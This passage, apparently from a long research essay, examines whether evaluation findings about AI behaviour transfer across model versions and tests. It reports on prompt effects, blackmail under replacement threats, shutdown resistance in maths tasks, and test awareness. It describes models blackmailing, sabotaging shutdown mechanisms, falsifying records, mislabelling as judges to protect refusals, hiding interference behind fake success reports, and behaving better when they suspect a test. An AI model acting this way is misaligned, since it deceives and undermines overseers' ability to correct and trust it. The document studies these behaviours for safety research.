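Labels for reasoning effort are also hard to compare. "High" meant 16,000 reasoning tokens for some of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested and a built-in setting for others. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the amount of reasoning they requested and the amount a model produced. OpenAI sets GPT-5.5 to medium effort by default, while the forum's table lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.2, so a team that keeps the default when it moves from GPT-5.2 to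 GPT-5.5 will also change the effort.

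## Does an effect survive the next version's training?

Each new model version comes from further or different training, so it may respond differently to any factor that evaluators studied in the previous version. Training can change a factor's effect in at least three ways.

*Absorption* means that the model learns to do without an instruction what it used to be instructed to do. Suppose an instruction to pass on all criticism cuts the office assistant's withholding rate from 25% to 5%. If the next version passes on criticism without the instruction, the rate is 5% either way and the instruction has no effect.

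*Targeted training* uses scenarios like those in which evaluators saw a behaviour. After this training, the replacement notice may stop affecting the behaviour in such scenarios but still affect it elsewhere.

A *changed disposition* is broader. If the notice worked through a general willingness to break rules to reach a goal, and training weakens that willingness, the notice should lose most of its effect in unfamiliar scenarios too.

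The invented figures below show the rate of withheld criticism without and then with the factor.

| What training did | Factor | Old version | New version, tested scenario | New version, unfamiliar scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Instruction to pass on criticism | 25% → 5% | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% |
| Targeted training | Replacement notice | 10% → 25% | 1% → 1% | 10% → 25% |
| Changed disposition | Replacement notice | 10% → 25% | 1% → 1% | 2% → 3% |

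Absorption is fairly easy to recognise, because the new version's rate without the factor matches the old version's rate with it. But targeted training and a changed disposition can't be told apart in the tested scenario.

### Prompts that newer models may not need

The instruction to reason step by step is a likely case of absorption. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly and another told it to think step by step. In the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 4.4 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). In the three reasoning models, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini,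 and lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Of the two Gemini Flash models, only the newer one has built-in reasoning. Absorption would explain the difference between them, since a reasoning model works through the problem whether or not the prompt asks it to. The control condition then already includes the treatment, as in many chain-of-thought comparisons. Asking the reasoning models to work through the problem still made them take 20% to 80% longer to answer, but it added little to their accuracy.

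Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, directly compared three pairs of older and newer models on 218 Python programming tasks, each worded in five ways. One wording was a plain request. The others added two examples, an instruction to reason step by step, a mixture of correct and incorrect worked examples, or an instruction to reason in code. Each model answered every version of every task three times, giving 19,620 answers in total. After exclusions, 195 tasks remained. The table shows how many of these each model solved with the plain request, and how many more or fewer it solved with each technique, averaged over the three runs.

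| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong examples | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

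Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the techniques "age" differently in each family. They say newer GPT models gain less from elaborate prompts, or even do worse with them, while Qwen models continue to benefit from examples. Their counts only partly support this. Among the GPT models, the gain from two examples shrank, but the gain from right and wrong examples did not. Qwen2 did worse with either kind of example and Qwen2.5 did better, so the effect changed direction in that family.

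They suggest that GPT models have absorbed what the prompts used to supply. If so, GPT-4o should do about as well with a plain request as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with examples. But GPT-4o solved only one more task than GPT-3.5 Turbo when both got the plain request, and five fewer when both got two examples. The gain from examples therefore shrank mainly because GPT-4o did worse with them, which absorption doesn't explain. The Mistral pair fits absorption better, since Mistral Large solved almost 12 more tasks than the smaller model with the plain request, and the step-by-step instruction stopped helping. But Mistral Large has 123 billion parameters against 7 billion, so it is much more than an updated version of the smaller model.

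Many of these differences are also small enough to be noise, and Rudyk and colleagues did not test them for significance. Their study partly repeats an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues. On the same 195 tasks, two examples improved GPT-4o's success rate by about 4 percentage points in the earlier study and about 1 point in the new one. That difference, for the same model, is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

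All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced most of them several times since. The experiments show that a prompt's effect can shrink or reverse between related models, but they provide little evidence about which prompts still help current ones.

### The rise and fall of blackmail

A more serious example is blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic reported that threats of replacement and conflicts over goals could lead models to harm the companies they worked for. In its best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, every leading model in the original tests was surprisingly likely to blackmail, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Claude Opus 4 reached 96%.

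Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a post from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. An evaluator who had learned from Opus 4 that a shutdown threat causes blackmail would have been wrong about these later models in that scenario. The causal claim may have failed because Anthropic removed the cause, or only because it trained the models on similar situations. The difference matters to anyone who uses a Claude model in a situation Anthropic did not anticipate.

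In the full account, published under the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first asked why Claude 4 models had behaved this way. They came to favour a gap in safety training as the explanation, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so the model had not learned how to behave as an agent with access to a company's email. The researchers think it instead fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AI characters act, including from science fiction.

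Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a cancer research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also reduced it, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises. These results show that broader training data helps. They are weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because good examples might suppress a tendency whatever its origin.

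### Training on the test and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of removing the behaviour, most of which involved training Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of text. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three families of scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
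|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model declines and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | | 19% |

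In every example from the two sets of 30 million tokens, the model declined to misbehave. To produce the more successful set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules, and its answers then explained why the harmful act would be wrong. The researchers deleted the instructions before training. Training on the right action alone reduced misbehaviour by about a third, and training on the right action with the reasons reduced it by more than four-fifths.

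The advice set was unlike the tests because the user had the dilemma and the model only advised, with nothing to sabotage. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act with less human approval. This set matched the result of the larger set of scenarios similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. But it depended heavily on quality. Most of the benefit disappeared without the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

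The success of this advice is more likely to come from a change in some general disposition than from familiarity with the test. Anthropic's broader automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, supports this. The model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test reduced the tested misbehaviour but did not improve results on the broader assessment.

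Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, though it bore little resemblance to the tests. It cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through a later stage of training that rewarded harmless behaviour. That is some reason to expect a changed disposition to survive more training of the same kind, but Kutasov and colleagues do not claim it would survive training that accidentally rewards cheating.

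### Why a score near zero was not enough

A model trained on scenarios close to a test can do well on that test and still misbehave elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the expanded test suite. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had the broader training.

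These released models differ in many ways, so their training on ethical dilemmas may not be the only reason for this pattern. But the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 found the same pattern with the starting model held fixed. Together, these results are good evidence that a factor can stop affecting a test's results while still affecting the model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would have looked equally safe on the original test alone.

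*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of models' internal activity, describes the same thing happening in a model that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more generally misaligned as a result. Later safety training made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

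Sonnet 4.5 also said it recognised that it was being tested in more than 80% of runs on a set of 100 artificial scenarios, and it misbehaved in none of them. Anthropic's researchers tried to weaken this recognition by suppressing patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "fictional" or "test". Misbehaviour rose to between 0% and 9%, depending on the pattern. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The 9% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 14 results, each based on only 100 prompts. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any suppression.

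The study of internal activity repeated the experiment on the blackmail scenario with a different method. Suppressing ideas related to testing cut the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0. In most of the other runs, it still refused to blackmail and gave ethical reasons.

Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, as Pan also argued from the system card, but most of it did not. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes a similarly mixed result in research on "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety rules. That training greatly reduced scheming, but part of the improvement came from models' awareness that they were being tested.

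This also affects how to read Anthropic's unbroken run of perfect scores, which begins with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic declined to publish that model's full results for the expanded suite, according to a passage of its system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Haiku 4.5 had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation of that kind.

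### New scenarios in 2026

If broad training had removed the cause of every such failure, later Claude models should also behave well in scenarios not used in training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. They wrote simulated workplaces in which another AI played the people, and ran each of three scenarios 20 times per model.

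In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that will remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and its team overrules the objection. In another, a company founder asks for help while hiding from investors that he paid himself $35,000. In the third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result, and the assistant can see evidence against it. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which Claude models behaved unacceptably.

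| Model | Blocked or altered the experiment without permission | Falsified company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

All these Claude models told the team when they had interfered with the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported a successful run.

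The fourth failure is the most relevant to causal claims, because Lynch and colleagues tested it by changing one sentence. They asked models to act as judges and label 18 records of an AI refusing its operator's instructions, such as instructions to help maintain a mass surveillance system. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told the judge that developers would use records labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. In a reversed version, they attached the same consequence to the label "compliant".

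As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases when the truthful label would discourage refusals, and in 3% when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 86% and 17%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the errors sharply, often because the judge refused to give a label. When the prompt offered an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges used it, but Opus 4.8 still mislabelled 17% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 27%.

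So a conflict between what a model favours and what its operator wants can still have a very large effect on Claude models that came after the blackmail had stopped. This fits the UK AISI finding that goal conflict tends to push many models in the same direction. But it does not show that the cause of the blackmail survived, because the judges were protecting another model's refusal to do harm, while the earlier models had tried to prevent their own shutdown. Training a model to reason about ethics could plausibly weaken its motive to prevent its own shutdown but leave its motive to protect another model's refusal unchanged, or even strengthen it.

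Lynch and colleagues did not test Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5 in the new scenarios, so their results cannot show whether the broader training made these failures rarer. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team searched for situations that would go wrong, refined them against particular models, and, for the labelling experiment, chose records involving values Claude models tend to defend. This choice of records makes comparisons between developers unreliable, but it is a much weaker explanation for a change of about 70 points in one model's answers to the same 18 records.

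### Telling a removed cause from a learned test

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to write new scenarios that keep the supposed cause but change almost everything else, then run each with and without that cause. For example, a model managing a warehouse might face a shutdown threat and have an incentive to falsify a stock count. If training changed a disposition, the threat should have little effect in any scenario. If training covered only the original test, the effect should return as the scenarios become less like the training data.

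Studies need to measure the effect of the threat as well as the rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's broader assessment found more misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 than in later models, but did not establish how much of it a threat or a goal conflict caused. The experiments that suppressed test recognition have the same limit, because they compared the model with and without the suppression, but not with and without the threat. Varying both in one experiment would show whether the threat regains its effect when the model no longer recognises a test.

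Rates near zero make it difficult to test whether an effect survives. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in 52,000 prompts, a rate of 1 in 26,000. If that were the rate without a threat, and a threat tripled it, researchers would need roughly 200,000 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would do better to study a milder act that the model sometimes commits, such as leaving a critical message out of a summary. They could also use a condition known to raise the rate, such as giving the AI a name other than Claude.

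The original scenario will become less useful for this purpose with every new version. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because both had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so their pre-training data could not have included it. The data for later models may well include it. A developer can keep a test out of its own training exercises, but descriptions of a famous scenario and of the right response are likely to reach the next model through ordinary internet text.

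## Does an explanation found in one test hold in another?

Researchers usually use an explanation of a model's earlier behaviour to predict how it will behave in a new situation. But two teams can measure similar behaviour and explain it differently, as happened with shutdown resistance, in which a model interferes with an attempt to turn it off.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, designed a task in which a model with access to a computer requests maths problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, the model sees a notice that requesting the next problem will shut it down, so if it continues as instructed, it loses the chance to submit anything. Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the instructions had told it to expect the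 notice and to comply.

In 2025, Google DeepMind rebuilt the task from Palisade's transcripts and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, counts an episode as compliant only if the model requests the next problem immediately after the notice. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes.

| Instructions about shutdown | When shutdown comes | Gemini complied at once |
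|---|---|---|
| None | Before the model can submit | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | Before the model can submit | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | Before the model can submit | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | Before the model can submit | 100% |
| No statement of priority | After the model submits | 100% |

The conditions in the last three rows also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes each. DeepMind wrote the priority text for Gemini, so the fact that it also worked on two models from another company is good evidence that its effect did not depend on a quirk of Gemini's.

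DeepMind also read Gemini's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing progress. DeepMind concluded that the failures came from uncertainty about which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

The successful prompt changed the priority, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems. Gemini had sometimes responded to the notice by issuing no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. The prompt included the extra instruction because DeepMind's strict rule counted that response as non-compliance. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply.

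### Why the two teams' results differ

Palisade's larger study seems to contradict DeepMind's. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. The models differed substantially, and some interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

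Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas DeepMind also counted episodes in which the model looked through some files and then complied. This difference can determine whether a prompt appears to work. Suppose that in 100 episodes, a model complies at once in 20, looks around before complying in 70 and disables the shutdown in 10. With a new prompt, the numbers are 80, 10 and 10. The prompt cuts non-compliance from 80% to 20% by DeepMind's rule, but leaves it at 10% by Palisade's.

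DeepMind scored resistance more strictly than Palisade did. This helps explain why DeepMind recorded 93% non-compliance for Gemini without any warning, although Palisade had found less resistance in Gemini than in o3. It cannot explain why DeepMind's best prompt eliminated resistance when some of Palisade's did not, because stricter scoring would increase the resistance recorded.

Wording explains part of that difference. DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, with its own scoring rule, and they were less effective than DeepMind's prompt. The environment and scoring were the same for both, so this gap must come from the prompts.

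The position of the instruction also matters. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. DeepMind put its text in the user's first message, so a company that moved the same text to the system prompt could not count on 100% compliance.

The result is also hard to explain by ambiguity alone. Developers generally intend system prompts to have more authority than users' messages, so putting the instruction in the system prompt should have made its priority clearer. Perhaps models gave more weight to the maths task because it came later and was more specific, but this is speculation. The remaining difference may come from the choice of models, since Palisade tested thirteen and DeepMind three.

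### Ambiguity, task completion and self-preservation

The two teams' explanations differ less than their headline numbers do. Schlatter and colleagues describe models that resist to complete a task, and DeepMind found the same motive in Gemini's reasoning. Neither explanation requires the model to value its own survival. DeepMind's control is good evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model that wanted to keep running would also have reason to resist after submitting its answers.

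The threat of replacement is a weaker test because DeepMind added it only to the prompt that gave shutdown priority, and Gemini already complied every time with that prompt. Suppose the threat triples the odds of resisting. If the rate without the threat were 1 in 10,000, it would rise to about 3 in 10,000, and 1,000 episodes would still most likely show no resistance. Adding the threat to the prompt with the ordinary advance warning would have been much more informative, because the same tripling of the odds would raise non-compliance from 16% to about 36%, which would be easy to detect.

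One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that a motive may still be present when clear instructions override it. On this view, the model infers that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal, but current models give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers could suppress each unwanted behaviour by adding a sentence to the prompt, but they would have to anticipate every such behaviour. The reader also expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

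In reply, the investigators distinguished a narrow motive, to resist shutdown because it would interrupt the assigned task, from a general motive to preserve itself whatever the task. They argued that the narrow motive and a tendency to follow instructions are enough to explain the model's results. They did not rule out a general motive, but they no longer considered this task evidence for one.

The reader answered that the distinction matters less than it seems, because almost any goal is harder to achieve after being shut down. A model could work this out again in every session without any lasting desire to survive. The investigators' main question was whether people can control a model's goals and constraints through instructions. They consider the danger much more manageable if a sentence giving shutdown priority reliably works than if the model brings its own goals to every task.

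The investigators' explanation fits this experiment better than a survival drive does. Resistance disappeared both when they removed the conflict and when they resolved it. But they conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not stop the resistance, because the user's intent is unclear in such an odd situation. Their explanation may therefore transfer to a new task even if their remedy does not, since someone would have to write a suitable instruction for each new conflict.

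Another reader suggested giving the model a goal through further training instead of the prompt. One of the investigators expected this to produce stronger resistance. The experiment would test whether the explanation still holds when the goal does not come from an instruction.

### Suspicion of a test as a hidden cause

Even after the advance warning, 16% of episodes were non-compliant, which seems strange given the explicit instruction to accept the shutdown. The investigators compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that getting around the announcement is part of the puzzle.

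According to a judge model, Gemini considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33% of non-compliant episodes without the warning and 89% of those with it, though there were far fewer non-compliant episodes with the warning. Multiplying these percentages by the non-compliance rates gives approximate shares of all episodes.

| Gemini's response | Without warning | With warning |
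|---|---|---|
| Complied at once | 7% | 84% |
| Did not comply, and wondered about the challenge | 31% | 14% |
| Did not comply, and did not wonder | 62% | 2% |

The warning nearly eliminated non-compliant episodes without this suspicion but only about halved those with it. That fits the escape-room explanation but does not prove that suspicion caused the resistance, because DeepMind gives no corresponding figures for the compliant episodes, and Gemini may have been just as suspicious in those.

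Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. It can act as an intermediate cause. A replacement notice might change the office assistant's behaviour directly, because the assistant responds to the threat, or indirectly, because the notice makes the office look staged. If y is withholding criticism, x is the notice and a is whether the model suspects a test, then

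P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(a | do(x)) P(y | do(x), a).

Suppose two versions of the assistant respond identically to the threat and differ only in how readily they suspect a test. Both withhold criticism in 10% of runs without the notice and 30% of runs with it when they don't suspect a test, but never withhold criticism when they do.

| Invented case | Suspects a test, without → with notice | Withholds criticism, without → with notice | Effect in points |
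|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, in a test | 10% → 20% | 9% → 24% | +15 |
| New version, in a test | 20% → 90% | 8% → 3% | −5 |
| Either version, in an office it believes is real | 0% → 0% | 10% → 30% | +20 |

An evaluator who tested the new version would conclude that the threat now makes the assistant more honest, while a customer would still see the original twenty-point increase in withheld messages. Reweighting is also harder here than with an ordinary effect modifier, because the notice changes how often the model becomes suspicious. The evaluator would need to know that rate in the customer's office both with and without the notice.

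### What makes models suspicious

The UK AISI study of twelve factors measured part of this indirect path. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted their equation again to the Claude 4.5 models, with stated awareness of a test as the outcome instead of misbehaviour. These models stated this awareness most often among those whose reasoning the team could consistently read.

The team had expected goal conflicts and threats to arouse the most suspicion, because the scenarios often discussed them over several paragraphs. Each at most doubled or halved the odds of stated awareness. Human oversight and whether the unsanctioned action would work, which the team had expected to matter less, had effects of similar size. The team concluded that awareness might limit how well their main results transfer, and that its causes may be harder to predict than those of misbehaviour.

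Doubling the odds that a model suspects a test can still distort the measured effect of a goal conflict. If the model suspects a test in 50% of runs without a conflict, doubling the odds raises this to 67% in runs with one. In the extreme case where suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, the share of runs in which the model might misbehave falls from 50% to 33%. The conflict would then have to raise the rate of misbehaviour in those runs by half to keep the overall rate unchanged. The effect on an unsuspecting model could therefore be larger than the measured one.

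Even a meaningless detail might affect behaviour by making a model suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that labelling the model's reasoning section "scratchpad reasoning" had a small effect on behaviour in the most capable group of models. The label is common in published alignment tests, and they treat the result as some evidence that models have learned to act differently when they see it.

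Training that has nothing to do with safety tests can still change how readily a model becomes suspicious. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers examined a stage of o3's training that aimed to improve its abilities and included no alignment exercises. Stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage but stayed at zero in tests of ability.

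In one of their environments, the model takes a quiz that it knows is an evaluation. When the model was told that high scores would block its deployment, reasoning about the evaluation became much more common during training. There was no such increase when it was told that low scores would block deployment. Varying this incentive therefore also changes how much the model reasons about being evaluated.

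### From 2% to 96%

The UK AI Security Institute found that, in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The institute published the finding in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

At that rate, a replacement notice can do little to make the model more suspicious, so most of the indirect path seen in earlier versions would disappear. But the test would then measure almost entirely how a suspicious model behaves. Only about 40 of 1,000 runs would show no stated suspicion, leaving roughly 20 with the notice and 20 without it to estimate the effect on an unsuspecting model.

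Suspicion seems to be far rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses and about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent. These are different models from Mythos 5.2, and the researchers counted only cases that a first filter had flagged, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a huge factor for suspicion to be about as common in ordinary use as in tests.

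A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic used a different measure for Mythos 5.2, in which a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity decides whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts from the company's automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures show neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model that becomes more cautious and one that starts playing along with a puzzle could get the same score.

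A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested can mislead in either direction. For example, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test questions from real users' messages using the internal activity of six open-weight models. But at least 94% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. That signal may partly reflect differences in topic between the test questions and users' messages, rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

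A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation may also be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

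### Experiments that vary suspicion itself

Researchers have to vary a model's suspicion that it is being tested to learn how that suspicion affects its behaviour. Anthropic did this by suppressing ideas related to testing inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and blackmail returned in a few runs.

Other experiments vary how the prompt describes the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models act when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in similar decisions in real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

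Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt and found that the model's success rate depended on its belief about how to pass. Telling the model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false objective lowered the rate substantially.

What a model thinks a test rewards helps to explain why awareness of being tested has such different effects across experiments. Gemini may have treated the shutdown notice as an obstacle, while Sonnet 4.5 apparently took the blackmail scenario as a test of ethics. This may also explain why the bare evaluation notice used by Qi and colleagues had no consistent effect across their three tasks. A causal graph with a single node for "suspects a test" would miss the difference, so it would also need to include what the model thinks the test rewards.

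A model's response to information about a test can change abruptly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that gives a model an easy opportunity to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, which reveals the test and hints at its objective. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2 but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The odds of cheating fell by a factor of about seven in the newer model and about 1.2 in the older one.

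peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The comparison covers one environment, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheated there when it hardly cheated in most others, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, which suggests that its good behaviour elsewhere depends partly on recognising a trap.

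Such a dependence has at least two possible reasons. A model may have merely overfitted to the look of tests, or it may change its behaviour in tests to serve a different objective outside them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of model, which can behave identically in every test.

Evaluators can still find out whether a factor changes behaviour by making the model suspect a test. In the office experiment, they could vary the replacement notice and a sentence about the test's objective independently. They could also replace the routine control message with an equally dramatic but unthreatening one, such as news of a burst pipe, and check that it makes the model mention a test about as often as the notice does. If the notice still led to more withholding than the burst pipe did, the assistant's response to the threat would be a much better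 explanation than suspicion of a test.

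## Do internal mechanisms transfer better than behaviour?

Two versions of an office assistant could withhold criticism at very different rates and still process a replacement notice the same way until some late step. If so, a cause that researchers found inside the network might transfer better than one they inferred from behaviour alone. Internal findings can transfer to new inputs or versions, but those that transfer most reliably are often not the ones an evaluator needs.

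### Intervening inside a network

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Anyone with full access to the model can record these numbers, change them during a run, and see how that affects the output.

One common method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked models whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were true. They recorded the activations, ran the model on "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced a single activation with the one recorded for Paris. If this moves the verdict towards "true", the model uses information from that location to reach it. Like adding a replacement notice, this is an intervention, but on a variable inside the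 model.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. It doesn't change the model, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Researchers find one by disabling connections and keeping those whose removal changes the output most. To check the result, they disable everything else. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness as F(C|M)/F(M), the performance of the circuit C alone divided by that of the whole model M. A value near 1 means the circuit reproduces most of the behaviour.

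### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

The best evidence that internal causes are steadier is in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly after a change that should not affect the answer. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds, and the change replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

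Huang and colleagues' more successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that researchers have already found on ordinary questions. In the price task, the model works out intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower bound, and stores them in a known part of its activations. For each new question, they copy that part of the activations into runs on old questions that the model answered correctly. If the model computed the intermediate result properly on the new question, the old answers should change as the mechanism predicts. The more often they do, the more likely the new answer is to be correct.

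The other method, value probing, takes less compute. A classifier decodes the intermediate result from the same activations, and its confidence serves as the score. An activation on the border between "above" and "below" suggests the answer will be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows one change from each of their five tasks, with the best variant of each method. The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

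| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who did what to whom, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
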